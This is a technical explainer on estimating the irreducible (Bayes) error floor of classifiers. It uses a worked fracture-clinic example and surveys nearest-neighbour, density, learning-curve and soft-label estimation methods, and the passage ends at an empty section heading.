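# Estimating the irreducible error floor for AI in high-stakes judgment tasks

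## What an error floor is and what it depends on

The error floor of a judgment task is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on that task. Statisticians also call it the Bayes error. A classifier is any procedure that assigns each case one of a fixed set of answers. A program that marks documents "responsive" or "not responsive" to a request in a lawsuit is a classifier, and so is a lawyer who does the same job by hand. Some errors happen because the classifier overlooks something that a better one would have used. Others would remain however good the classifier was, because the available material does not settle the answer or because competent people would disagree about it. The floor includes only this second kind of error.

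The error floor matters most to people who must choose between improving a system and changing the task around it. Researchers have worked on estimating it since the 1970s, for a long time mostly on small or artificial datasets. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues studied the problem in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) because they kept meeting developers who wanted an accuracy that their noisy data ruled out. They proposed estimating the floor before spending money on training, and repairing the data if the target was out of reach.

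### Labels, posteriors and the reference standard

Counting errors requires deciding which answers are right. A hard label is a single recorded answer for a case, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". A soft label is a probability attached to the case, often the share of labellers who gave an answer. If 17 of 20 radiologists report a fracture, the soft label for "fracture" is 0.85. The reference standard is the full set of answers an evaluator uses to score a system. It may consist of one reader's hard labels, a panel's majority votes, or later facts such as what a surgeon found.

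Reference standards are often less reliable than the name suggests. In *Imprecise Oracles Impose Limits to Predictability in Supervised Learning*, Sifar and Srivastava (2021) contrast judging whether a picture contains an elephant, on which nearly everyone agrees, with judging whether a tweet is toxic. They also studied choices between gambles, where people did not always choose the same way when given the same problem again. The leading models predicted people's choices better than the same people's previous answers did, which suggests that those choices are imperfect as ground truth.

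The posterior is the probability of each answer given everything the classifier sees about a case. For example, the posterior probability of "fracture" is the fraction of cases with that answer among all cases that would look exactly the same to the classifier. It is a property of the cases, not of any program, and nobody observes it directly. A soft label or a program's confidence score can serve as an estimate, but either may be far off.

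### The formula, and why nothing beats it

Take one X-ray film for which the posterior for "fracture" is 0.85. A classifier that sees only the film has to treat all films that look like this one alike. If it answers "fracture" it is wrong 15% of the time, and if it answers "no fracture" it is wrong 85% of the time. Choosing at random between the two answers gives an error somewhere in between. So the best anyone can do on this film is one minus the largest posterior, and the floor is the average of that quantity over all cases:

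$$\text{error floor} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\,\Big]$$

Here $x$ is everything the classifier sees, $y$ runs over the possible answers, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the population of cases.

A theorem in *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) extends the argument to classifiers that use randomness, provided the random element carries no information about the true answer beyond what the inputs carry. A classifier could therefore get below the floor only by using something missing from the list of inputs, which would mean the list was incomplete.

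The arithmetic is easiest to follow with an invented example, a fracture clinic. Its patients come because another doctor suspects a break, so most of them have one. A program gets one X-ray per patient, and the X-rays fall into three groups.

| Share of films | Posterior for "fracture" | Error of the best answer | Contribution to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 0.85 | 15% | 3.0 points |
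| 10% | 0.55 | 45% | 4.5 points |

The contributions add up to a floor of 8.2%, and more than half of that comes from a tenth of the films. If the clinic's current program has an error rate of 12%, its reducible error, the part above the floor that a better model could remove, is 3.8 points.

Those 3.8 points are a maximum. Reaching the floor would take exact knowledge of the posteriors, which no finite set of training cases supplies. The floor itself is also an estimate in any real task, and the estimate can be soft. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines a classifier that labels the emotions in online comments and scores how close it has come to its floor. For the same measured error, that score runs from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on how the floor is estimated. At the low end there is a lot left to gain and at the high end nothing. (A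 score above 1 puts the classifier below its own floor, which the paper rightly treats as an alarm about the estimate and not as superhuman performance.)

### What moves the floor

The error floor depends on the inputs. Suppose the clinic gives every patient in the 0.55 group a second test, such as a CT scan. The result raises the probability of fracture to 0.91 in 55% of them and lowers it to 0.11 in the other 45%. The average must still be 0.55, but the best answer is now "fracture" for the first subgroup, with a 9% error rate, and "no fracture" for the second, with an 11% error rate. The group's unavoidable error drops from 45% to 9.9%, and the clinic's floor drops from 8.2% to about 4.7%, without any improvement in the models. The floor is still 8.2% for a program that reads only the film, so 3.5 of the 7.3 points between the 12% program and the new floor can be eliminated only by using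 the scans.

Adding an input can lower the error floor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two classes that overlap along one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. An extra input can never raise the floor, because a classifier can ignore it. It can make the floor harder to reach, though, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

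So far, an answer has been correct if it matched whether the bone was actually broken, which follow-up could confirm. Many tasks have no follow-up, and the correct answer is whatever a qualified reader would say. If the three numbers in the table are instead the shares of readers who would report a fracture, the arithmetic is the same, and the floor is still 8.2% when answers are scored against one reader picked at random.

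The floor changes if the program is scored against the majority of three readers who vote independently. If a share $p$ of readers would say "fracture", at least two out of three do so with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$. For the three groups that gives 0.9997, 0.939 and 0.575, and the floor falls to about 5.5%, although the films, the readers and the best program are the same. With ever larger panels the floor would shrink towards zero, because more than half of the readers in each group lean towards "fracture" and a large enough vote would almost always come out that way. The majority label would not show that nearly half the readers still disagree with it on every film in the hardest group.

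Evaluators often summarise such disagreement with kappa, a measure of inter-annotator agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the clinic, two randomly chosen readers agree on 88.6% of films. But readers report a fracture 91.8% of the time overall, so chance alone would produce agreement on 84.9%, and kappa is only 0.24. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa can be used as the error floor.

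The way people produced the labels can matter as much as how many of them voted. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give an example in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its labels can be treated as if people had assigned them before the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, between 47 and 63 people labelled each test picture after the shrinking, when many objects are harder to make out. On a two-class version of the task, a floor calculated from the CIFAR-10H labels is higher than the 0.05% error that an image model achieves on the original labels. The model's error can be below this floor because the two were calculated from different reference standards.

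The floor is an average over a population of cases, so it changes with the mix. If the clinic lets an older program clear the easy 70% and sends only the remaining films to the new one, the floor on what the new program sees is 25%, even though the posterior for each film is unchanged. An organisation that measures the floor on a random sample, then deploys the system only on cases left after an earlier filter removes the easy ones, will underestimate the floor in deployment.

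The posteriors also depend on the population. In the clinic, 91.8% of patients have a fracture, so the odds are about 11 to 1 before anyone looks at a film. A film with a posterior of 0.55 lowers those odds to nearly even, so it is evidence against a fracture. Its posterior is that high only because most patients referred to the clinic have one. At a hospital where half the patients have fractures, the same kind of film would have a posterior of about 0.10, assuming that broken bones look the same in both places and so do intact ones. The floor there is 16.5%.

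**Measure.** The table does not show that the clinic's best program reaches the 8.2% floor without looking at a film. "Fracture" is the more likely answer in all three groups, so the program answers "fracture" every time. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, describe the general problem that when one answer is rare, a classifier can score a low error rate by always giving the common one, without having learned anything.

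Two other measures avoid this. Balanced error is the average of two rates, the share of true positives that the classifier misses and the share of true negatives that it wrongly flags. The always-"fracture" program misses no fracture and flags every intact bone, so its balanced error is 50%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to classifiers that give each case a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is worthless and 1 is perfect. (Much of the literature abbreviates both "Bayes error rate" and "balanced error rate" to BER, so a reader has to check which one a paper means.)

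Each measure has its own best achievable value. The formulas from Ushio and colleagues give the clinic a lowest possible balanced error of 16.5% and a highest possible AUC of about 0.87. The 16.5% is the same as in the half-and-half hospital because balanced error weights the two answers as if they were equally common. The best program also depends on the measure. To reach 16.5%, a program must report a fracture only for the films in the 0.99 group, which means missing about a quarter of all fractures. Few clinics would want that program either. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision at hand and how bad each mistake would be. Error rate is the special case in which every mistake is equally bad.

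Rarity also distorts comparisons between floors. An error floor can never exceed the frequency of the rarer answer, because always giving the common answer is wrong only that often. In the emotion data, the floors for single labels run from 0.33% for grief to 21.8% for neutral. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* uses these floors to show which emotions are hard to predict in principle, but that reading is only partly safe. Grief is among the rarest labels in the collection, so its low floor does not show that people find grief easy to recognise.

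### Three sources of a measured floor

An estimated error floor of 8%, for example, may come from label noise, genuine ambiguity or missing information, and usually comes from a mixture of them.

Label noise consists of answers in the records that the labeller would withdraw on careful reconsideration or that were entered incorrectly. Suppose a software fault replaces one in ten of the clinic's recorded answers with a coin flip. Renggli and colleagues show that randomising a fraction $\rho$ of labels among $C$ possible answers changes a floor $R$ to $R+\rho(1-1/C-R)$. The clinic's measured floor therefore rises from 8.2% to 12.4%. The best program still makes the same calls and misjudges 8.2% of the bones. The extra 4.2 points come from errors in the records, and an organisation that took them for a property of the task would give up on improvement too early.

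Genuine ambiguity is disagreement that remains when competent, careful people judge the same case under the same rules. For example, some readers find a tweet toxic while others find it merely rude. Rechecking the labels does not lower the error floor in such cases, because nobody made a mistake. A more precise rule or a decision about whose judgment counts would lower it, but either would change the definition of the correct answer.

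Missing information means that the input lacks facts that would settle the matter. For example, *Probe Before You Preach* deals with diagnosing, from a pupil's wrong answer to an algebra problem, which mistaken rule the pupil followed. Different mistaken rules can lead to the same wrong answer. If two equally likely rules do so, and there is a 10% chance that the pupil merely slipped, each rule has a posterior probability of 0.45 and the best diagnosis is wrong 55% of the time. Another problem, chosen so that the two rules give different answers, could separate them. Faulty measurement is also a form of missing information, since a blurred film contains less information than a sharp one. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) lists measurement noise, along with mislabelled samples, among the reasons why classes overlap.

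A film whose most likely label has a probability of 0.55 adds an error of 45% to the average whether the records are sloppy, the radiologists are split or the bone is hidden behind another bone. Finding the cause takes repeated labelling and a closer look at individual cases. This is worth doing because each cause needs a different remedy, and a better model would not fix any of them.

### How much of "irreducible" is real

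Machine-learning researchers usually discuss this as a distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is the part due to chance, which they call irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty is the part due to lack of knowledge, which they call reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

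The objection is that the line between reducible and irreducible error depends on the analyst's choices. In the fracture clinic, the CT scan turned irreducible error into error that a model could remove, and *JUCAL* (2026) states more generally that measuring additional features reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this and quote the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote in 2009 that the concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". The line can also move during a conversation. In an example from ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a chatbot faces a vague question. Its uncertainty is irreducible given only the words so far, but reducible if it may ask a follow-up question, and it becomes irreducible again when the chatbot stops asking.

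Researchers also disagree about how to classify error caused by the choice of model. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data is collected. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found that one school calls this error aleatoric, because more data cannot remove it as long as the model is a straight line, while another calls it epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. The dispute is still open. According to Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Bickford Smith and colleagues hold that two categories are too few for what researchers want to express, while Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the split and attribute its failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

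Most of this dispute does not apply to the error floor, because the floor is the lowest error that any possible classifier could achieve. If a curved model would remove some of a straight-line model's error, that error counts as reducible. The floor still depends on the inputs, the definition of "correct", the population and the error measure. Once those four are fixed, the floor is one definite number, and any classifier's error divides exactly into the floor and a reducible part.

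The split is just as exact for systems that report probabilities instead of answers. Suppose a program reports 0.9 for a film whose posterior probability of a fracture is 0.55, and the penalty is the squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for a fracture, 0 for none). The expected penalty is 0.37. About 0.12 of it, $(0.9-0.55)^2$, comes from reporting the wrong probability and would vanish if the program reported 0.55. The other 0.25 remains whatever the program reports. Alamri and colleagues give the general identity, which holds for every strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the system reports the true probability.

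*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates practical irreducibility, which is relative to a chosen model, from fundamental irreducibility, which is built into a physical theory. Very little error in a law firm or a hospital is fundamentally irreducible, so "irreducible" has the weaker, practical meaning here. Some further fact, obtainable with enough effort or money, would usually settle whether a bone is broken. But no measurement can settle whether a post is hateful until someone decides whose judgment to measure.

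Error can be reducible even when more of the same data would not reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows this with a small counterexample that has two types of case. Every training case is type 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. For type 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, which is the same for all cases. However many type-0 cases a system has seen, it has only a 50% chance of getting a type-1 case right, but a single labelled type-1 case would let it get them all right. The error floor for type 1 is therefore zero. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. A film reader trained only on adults may face roughly the second kind when it reads a child's film.

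Many methods output separate scores for aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty, but these scores are poor evidence about the error floor. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two scores, computed for a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Scores this closely correlated do not separate the uncertainty a better model could remove from the uncertainty that would remain.

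## Estimating the floor from labelled examples

Most organisations that want to estimate an error floor have an archive of past cases with one recorded answer each, such as hospital films with one report per film, or legal documents that one reviewer marked "responsive" or "not responsive". The formula for the floor needs the posterior of every case, but a single label gives little information about it. A film labelled "fracture" might have a posterior of 0.99 or 0.55. Statisticians get round this by using the labels of similar cases. If a hundred films look almost the same and 85 of them are labelled "fracture", the posterior for such films is probably close to 0.85. All methods that work from single labels rely on some version of this idea, so their accuracy depends on how well they judge which cases are similar.

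### Nearest neighbours

The best-known method starts from a crude classifier that labels a new film by copying the label of the most similar film in the archive. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that the error rate of this one-neighbour rule, given unlimited data, sets both an upper and a lower limit on the floor.

With enough films in the archive, the film nearest to a new one is practically identical to it and has the same posterior probability $\eta$ of "fracture". The new film's true answer and the label copied from the nearest film are each "fracture" with probability $\eta$, independently of each other. The copying rule is wrong when the two differ, which happens with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. For a film with a posterior of 0.85, the rule has an error rate of 25.5%, compared with 15% for the best possible answer.

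Now let $r$ be the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, which is the best classifier's error on the film. The one-neighbour error is then $2r(1-r)$. Since $r$ is at most one half, this is never less than $r$, so the rule cannot beat the floor. The function $2r(1-r)$ also bends downwards, so its average over all films cannot exceed its value at the average $r$, and the average $r$ is the floor $R$. If $E_1$ is the rule's error rate with unlimited data, then

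$$R \;\le\; E_1 \;\le\; 2R(1-R)$$

Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the inequality for every distribution. Solving the right-hand half for $R$ gives a lower limit:

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2E_1}}{2}$$

If the one-neighbour rule is wrong 10% of the time, the square root is 0.894 and the lower limit is 5.3%. The floor lies between 5.3% and 10%. (With ten possible answers instead of two, a slightly different formula gives 5.1%.)

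The interval is wide because the same error rate can arise from different spreads of uncertainty over the cases. An error of 10% could come from a task in which the best answer to every case has a 5.3% chance of being wrong, or from one in which 80% of cases are certain and the other 20% are coin flips. In the second task, no classifier could do better than 10%. In the fracture clinic, the limiting error is 11.4%, which is also the rate at which two randomly chosen readers disagree, because copying a neighbour's label amounts to asking a second reader. The floor therefore lies between 6.1% and 11.4%, and its true value is 8.2%.

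Using more neighbours narrows the interval. For two classes and $k > 2$ neighbours, *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* gives a lower limit of the classifier's error rate divided by $1+\sqrt{1/k}$. With 25 neighbours and an error rate of 10%, the floor is at least 8.3%.

All of this assumes unlimited data. In a real archive the nearest film is only roughly similar, and its posterior may be quite different. The upper limit still holds, apart from chance variation in the test cases, because the floor cannot exceed the error rate of any classifier. The lower limit, however, can be far above the true floor. In the hospital where half the patients have fractures and the floor is 16.5%, a worthless similarity measure would make the neighbour's label a coin flip. The rule would then be wrong 50% of the time, and the formula would give a "lower limit" of 50%.

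Comparing images pixel by pixel can be a poor way to measure how similar two cases are. Two X-rays of the same kind of fracture, taken from different angles, can differ in more pixels than X-rays of a broken and an intact bone taken from the same angle. Researchers therefore usually pass each case through a network trained on other data, which turns it into a list of numbers (an embedding) that places cases with similar content close together. The embedding may discard a detail that matters, so the floor for a classifier that uses only the embedding can be higher than the floor for the original X-rays.

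### Densities and divergences

A density estimator approximates how common each kind of film is among broken bones and among intact ones, then combines the two by Bayes' rule into a posterior. Kernel density estimation, a common version, puts a bell-shaped bump of probability on every recorded case and adds the bumps up. If the bumps are too narrow, each film is covered only by its own bump, every posterior comes out close to 0 or 1, and the estimated floor drops towards zero.

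Adding features pushes cases further apart and makes this failure more likely. The simulations in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* used artificial data with known floors between 1% and 49%. In one scenario, where each class formed two or three clusters, the typical (root-mean-square) error of kernel density estimation was 1.6 percentage points with two features and 28 points with ten. The ten-feature estimates were about as inaccurate as always estimating a floor of zero.

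A divergence estimator measures only how far the two populations differ. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of the two answers, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the densities of films within each. The floor is then

$$R=\tfrac12\Big(1-\int |p_1f_1(x)-p_2f_2(x)|\,dx\Big)$$

If the populations never overlap, the integral is 1 and the floor is zero. If they are identical, a film doesn't help tell them apart, so the best policy is always to give the more common answer, and the floor is the smaller of the two shares.

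Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, rewrote this so that it needs only the ratio of the two densities. They estimate the ratio at each case by counting how many cases of each class lie within a fixed distance. The mean squared error of the simple version of their estimator shrinks slowly when there are many features. It is proportional to $N^{-2\gamma/(\gamma+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of cases, $d$ the number of features, and $\gamma$ a measure of smoothness that is at most 1. For an image of 784 pixels, ten times as much data reduces the mean squared error by about 0.6%.

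They then combined the counts from several distances, with weights that cancel most of the error, so that the mean squared error shrinks as $1/N$ whatever the dimension. But the proof requires densities with at least as many derivatives as there are features, which nobody can check for real images with 784 features. For MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, they estimated the floor at 0.14%, and the best classifier in their comparison had an error rate of 0.21%.

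Another method, based on the Henze–Penrose divergence, joins all the cases into one network with the shortest possible total length and counts the links between cases with different labels. With unlimited data, the share of such links approaches the average of $2\eta(1-\eta)$. The one-neighbour error approaches the same quantity, so this method leaves the same kind of gap between the limits.

### Generative models with a known floor

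Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, calculated the exact floor for generated images that approximate real ones, rather than an approximate floor for the real images. They trained normalizing flows, which are networks that learn a reversible mapping between images and points in bell-shaped clouds, one cloud per class. The floor for the clouds is easy to compute. For two equally common classes whose centres lie two standard deviations apart, it is the chance that a point lies more than one standard deviation from its own centre in the direction of the other, which is 15.9%. A reversible mapping preserves information, so the images that the flow generates have exactly the same floor as the clouds.

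Whether the real images have that floor depends on how well the flow imitates them. Theisen and colleagues estimated floors for 11 standard sets of small images, and for six of them the estimate was higher than an error rate that some classifier had already achieved. For CIFAR-10 the estimate was 2.46%, which cannot be the floor because the best classifier's error was 0.3%. They emphasise that the estimates rank the datasets by difficulty much as the best classifiers do, which counts in the estimates' favour. For MNIST the method gave 0.01%, about a thirteenth of the figure from Noshad and colleagues. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to check how close such an estimate is to the truth. Memory limits also restricted them to images of 32 by 32 pixels, while a diagnostic X-ray is typically more than a thousand pixels across.

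The flows are more useful for testing classifiers. Spreading the clouds out makes the classes overlap more, so the researchers could generate datasets with almost any floor and train ordinary classifiers on 60,000 of the images. On easy versions of the digit and clothing pictures, a modern network's error rate came close to the floor, but on harder versions the gap was larger. A strong model's error rate may therefore be a poor estimate of the floor in tasks where the floor is high.

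### Extrapolating a learning curve

Another approach is to train the same kind of model on growing amounts of data and watch the error level off. The usual assumption is a power law plus a constant,

$$\text{error}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, and the analyst reads the constant $c$ as the floor. Suppose a program has error rates of 16%, 12% and 10% after training on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 films. Each fourfold increase in data halves the improvement, so the remaining improvements would be 1 point, half a point and so on, and the curve heads for 8%.

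That figure is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the last measurement were 10.5%, the fitted constant would be 9.6%, and if it were 9.5%, the constant would be 5.3%. An error rate of 10% measured on 1,000 films has a standard error of about one point, so a half-point shift could easily occur by chance. More points on the curve help only modestly. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) applies the same formula to ordinary tables of data, fitting three unknowns to seven points for each curve. All 1,648 fits converged, which means the software found a best curve each time but doesn't show that the constants are right.

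The shape of the curve is also an assumption. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), error falls exponentially if the situations a learner must master are all equally common, and as a power law if a few are common and many are rare. An exponential curve also passes exactly through 16%, 12% and 10%, but it levels off at just under 10%. The same three measurements give a floor of 8% or almost 10% depending on which curve is assumed, and they aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

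Interpreting the constant as a property of the data became prominent with large neural networks. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict images, videos and mathematics problems piece by piece. They measured each model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually comes next. In every domain they trained models on, the loss followed a power law plus a constant, which they interpreted as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model of the same type, with unlimited data, could reproduce the data exactly. Entropy is not an error rate, so it does not translate directly into a share of wrong answers.

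One way to check the constant is to estimate it from both the curve against model size and the curve against computing power. For tiny images the two estimates nearly matched, at 3.12 and 3.13. For mathematics problems they were 0.28 and 0.14, and the team thought a training setting might explain the difference. For language, the curve had not begun to flatten even with results from GPT-3, the largest model in the comparison, so it gave no meaningful estimate.

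Later work has made the method look harder to apply. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of larger ones. The results depended on how many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, the team tried at each model size. With 4 combinations no regular curve appeared, with 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and an accurate curve took 256. They also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even when the curve is visible. This warning applies especially to estimating a floor, which requires extrapolating to unlimited data.

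When a curve does flatten, the cause may be something other than the floor:

- **The architecture.** Theisen and colleagues trained four architectures on the same generated clothing pictures, from a simple linear classifier to a modern network. The newer designs had lower error rates, and all four stayed above the known floor. An engineer who had only the linear classifier could have taken its limit for the task's.
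- **The data.** A film reader may level off because all its training films come from adults, or because faulty records hold up the measured error, as in the clinic with the software fault. The schematic curves in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) show gains from better measurement, along with a higher curve for a weaker learning algorithm.
- **The metric.** Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs. Classification error kept falling with model size even among models whose original loss had almost stopped improving.

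The constant also depends on how much of each case the model sees. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains, a language model's loss approaches the entropy of the text given the preceding words, and more preceding words can only lower that entropy. The error of a program that reads only the first page of each contract would level off at a different point from that of one that reads the whole file.

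### Testing an estimator when nobody knows the floor

Researchers long tested these estimators on artificial data, where they could calculate the true floor, but good results there do not guarantee good results on real photographs or reviews. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to test them on real data, which is to corrupt a known share of the labels and check whether the estimate rises by the right amount.

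The right amount comes from the formula that put the clinic's floor at 12.4% after the software fault, and a short calculation proves it. Replace each label, with probability $\rho$, by one drawn at random from the $C$ possible answers. An answer that had posterior $p$ now has posterior $(1-\rho)p+\rho/C$. All the posteriors shrink by the same factor and gain the same constant, so the most likely answer stays the most likely and the best classifier does not change its choices. Its average chance of being right was $1-R$ and is now $(1-\rho)(1-R)+\rho/C$. The new floor is therefore

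$$R_\rho = 1-(1-\rho)(1-R)-\frac{\rho}{C} = R+\rho\Big(1-\frac1C-R\Big)$$

If a task has two possible answers and a floor of 5%, randomising 20% of the labels raises the floor to 14%. The best classifier is still wrong on 5% of the other labels, which contributes 4 percentage points, and on half of the randomised ones, which contributes 10.

The original floor is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the lowest error rate anyone has achieved, which gives a range for the floor at every noise level. If the best known classifier has an error rate of 8%, then after randomising 20% of the labels the floor must be between 10% and 16.4%, and an estimator that returns 9% or 18% is wrong. Renggli and colleagues raised the noise in steps from none to complete and measured how far each estimator's results fell outside the range. An estimator whose results never fell outside it scores 0, and random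 guessing scores 1. They scored lower and upper limits separately.

They tested seven estimators, some in more than one variant, on three image datasets and three text datasets. The scores below are from the method that did best on each dataset, with its most favourable settings.

| Dataset | Best known error | Best score, lower limit | Best score, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.13% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
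| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 3.92% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.79% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 3.2% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Yelp (reviews, 5 ratings) | 27.8% | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour methods gave the best lower limits on every dataset. Kernel density estimation did poorly almost everywhere, with scores between 0.20 and 0.49 on both measures. No method was consistently best at upper limits. In one test on Yelp reviews, a simple logistic regression model gave a much better upper limit than the one-neighbour rule, which fits the principle that any good classifier's error is an upper limit on the floor. Renggli and colleagues recommend the one-neighbour rule and the shortest-network method for lower limits, partly because a user can choose settings for these methods by taking whichever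 give the lowest estimate. Doing the same for the other methods sometimes picks bad settings.

The perfect 0.00 for Yelp is misleading. The best known error is 27.8%, which makes the band so wide that estimates can vary a great deal and still fall inside it. Renggli and colleagues found that the method with the perfect score tracked the rising floor badly. The test is therefore weakest where no strong classifier exists yet, as when an organisation is deciding whether to build one. In the MNIST row, the best known error of 0.13% is just below the 0.14% floor that Noshad and colleagues had estimated, though the difference is only one of the 10,000 test images.

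FeeBee also spreads its artificial noise evenly across all cases. Real disagreement tends to be concentrated in the hard ones, so an estimator that tracks FeeBee's noise correctly may not track real disagreement.

### Scans, documents and sample size

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* used simulations with two classes to test how much data an estimate needs. It ran more than 2,500 simulations for each scenario and sample size, with the modest target that 95% of the estimates fall within a range less than 5 percentage points wide. With simple clusters and up to four features, the best general-purpose estimators needed at least 1,000 cases per class. In the hardest scenario, where the classes formed nested shells like a bull's-eye, they needed 2,500 per class with four features. With six or more features in that scenario, no estimator met the target at any sample size tested,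 and with 12 features the narrowest range was almost 15 points wide.

Part of the error in these estimates is unavoidable. In one simulation with 1,000 cases per class, even a classifier that used the exact posteriors had error rates that ranged over 3.6 points, because some samples happened to be easier than others. The rest is bias, which more data does not always remove. The curve relating each estimator's results to the true floor changed shape with the number of features and the type of data, so no single correction would work in every case.

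Even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a document has no natural numerical form. Such data must be embedded first, and Renggli and colleagues found that every estimator they tried needed a suitable transformation of the data. The result is an estimate of the floor given the embedding. If the estimate is high, the X-rays may be ambiguous, or the embedding may have lost details of the fracture lines. Comparing several embeddings helps, because a lower estimate from a better one shows that some of the supposed floor was reducible, but even the best available embedding may lose relevant information.

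Rare answers increase the number of labels needed. If 2% of the documents in a lawsuit are responsive, a random sample needs about 50,000 labelled documents to contain 1,000 responsive ones. For most scan and document tasks, single labels can therefore provide fairly good evidence that the floor is no higher than the best classifier's error, but much weaker evidence about how far below that it might be. An estimated floor close to the current error rate is a reason to check the labels and inputs before paying for a bigger model, but a poor reason to declare the task finished.

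Collecting more examples also won't help separate recording errors from honest disagreement if each example has only one label. Suppose two clinics have identical films. In the first, all readers would agree on every film, but a clerk records the wrong answer for 15% of the films in a certain group. In the second, the clerk makes no mistakes, but 15% of competent readers disagree with the rest about the films in that group. If one reader labels each film, the two archives have the same statistical distribution, so any formula will return the same floor for both, although only the first clinic has records to correct. An analyst could assume that recording errors are spread evenly and that honest disagreement is concentrated on borderline films, but this may be wrong, since a tired clerk may well make most mistakes on the difficult films.

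To tell the clinics apart, someone has to label the same films again. Repeated labels also remove the problem of dimension because, as Ushio and colleagues point out, an estimator that starts from soft labels does not use the films.

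## Estimating the floor from repeated human judgments

When 17 of 20 radiologists report a fracture on a film, the share who disagree with the majority is 15%. Averaging such minority shares over many films gives an estimate of the error floor. It takes no program, and nobody needs the films once the readers have finished. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed this method for tasks with two possible answers. If $c_i$ is the soft label of case $i$, and there are $n$ cases, the estimate is

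$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,\,1-c_i)$$

This is the formula for the floor, with a sample in place of the whole population. If every soft label equals the true posterior, the estimate is right on average, and it can miss only because the sampled cases happen to be easier or harder than usual. Each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its expected value, applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

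$$|\hat R-R|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8n}}$$

At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.7 points with 10,000. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so the margin is the same for 1,000 CT scans as for 1,000 tweets.

The method also suits confidential material, because a hospital can provide the shares without releasing the films. It can also work from confirmed fractures alone if the hospital knows the overall fracture rate $\theta$. A film's chance of appearing among fracture patients is proportional to its posterior $c$, and correcting for that gives $R=\theta\,\mathbb{E}_+[\min(1,(1-c)/c)]$, where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over fracture patients. For the fracture clinic, this formula gives the same 8.2% as before.

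### Why few labellers give too low a floor

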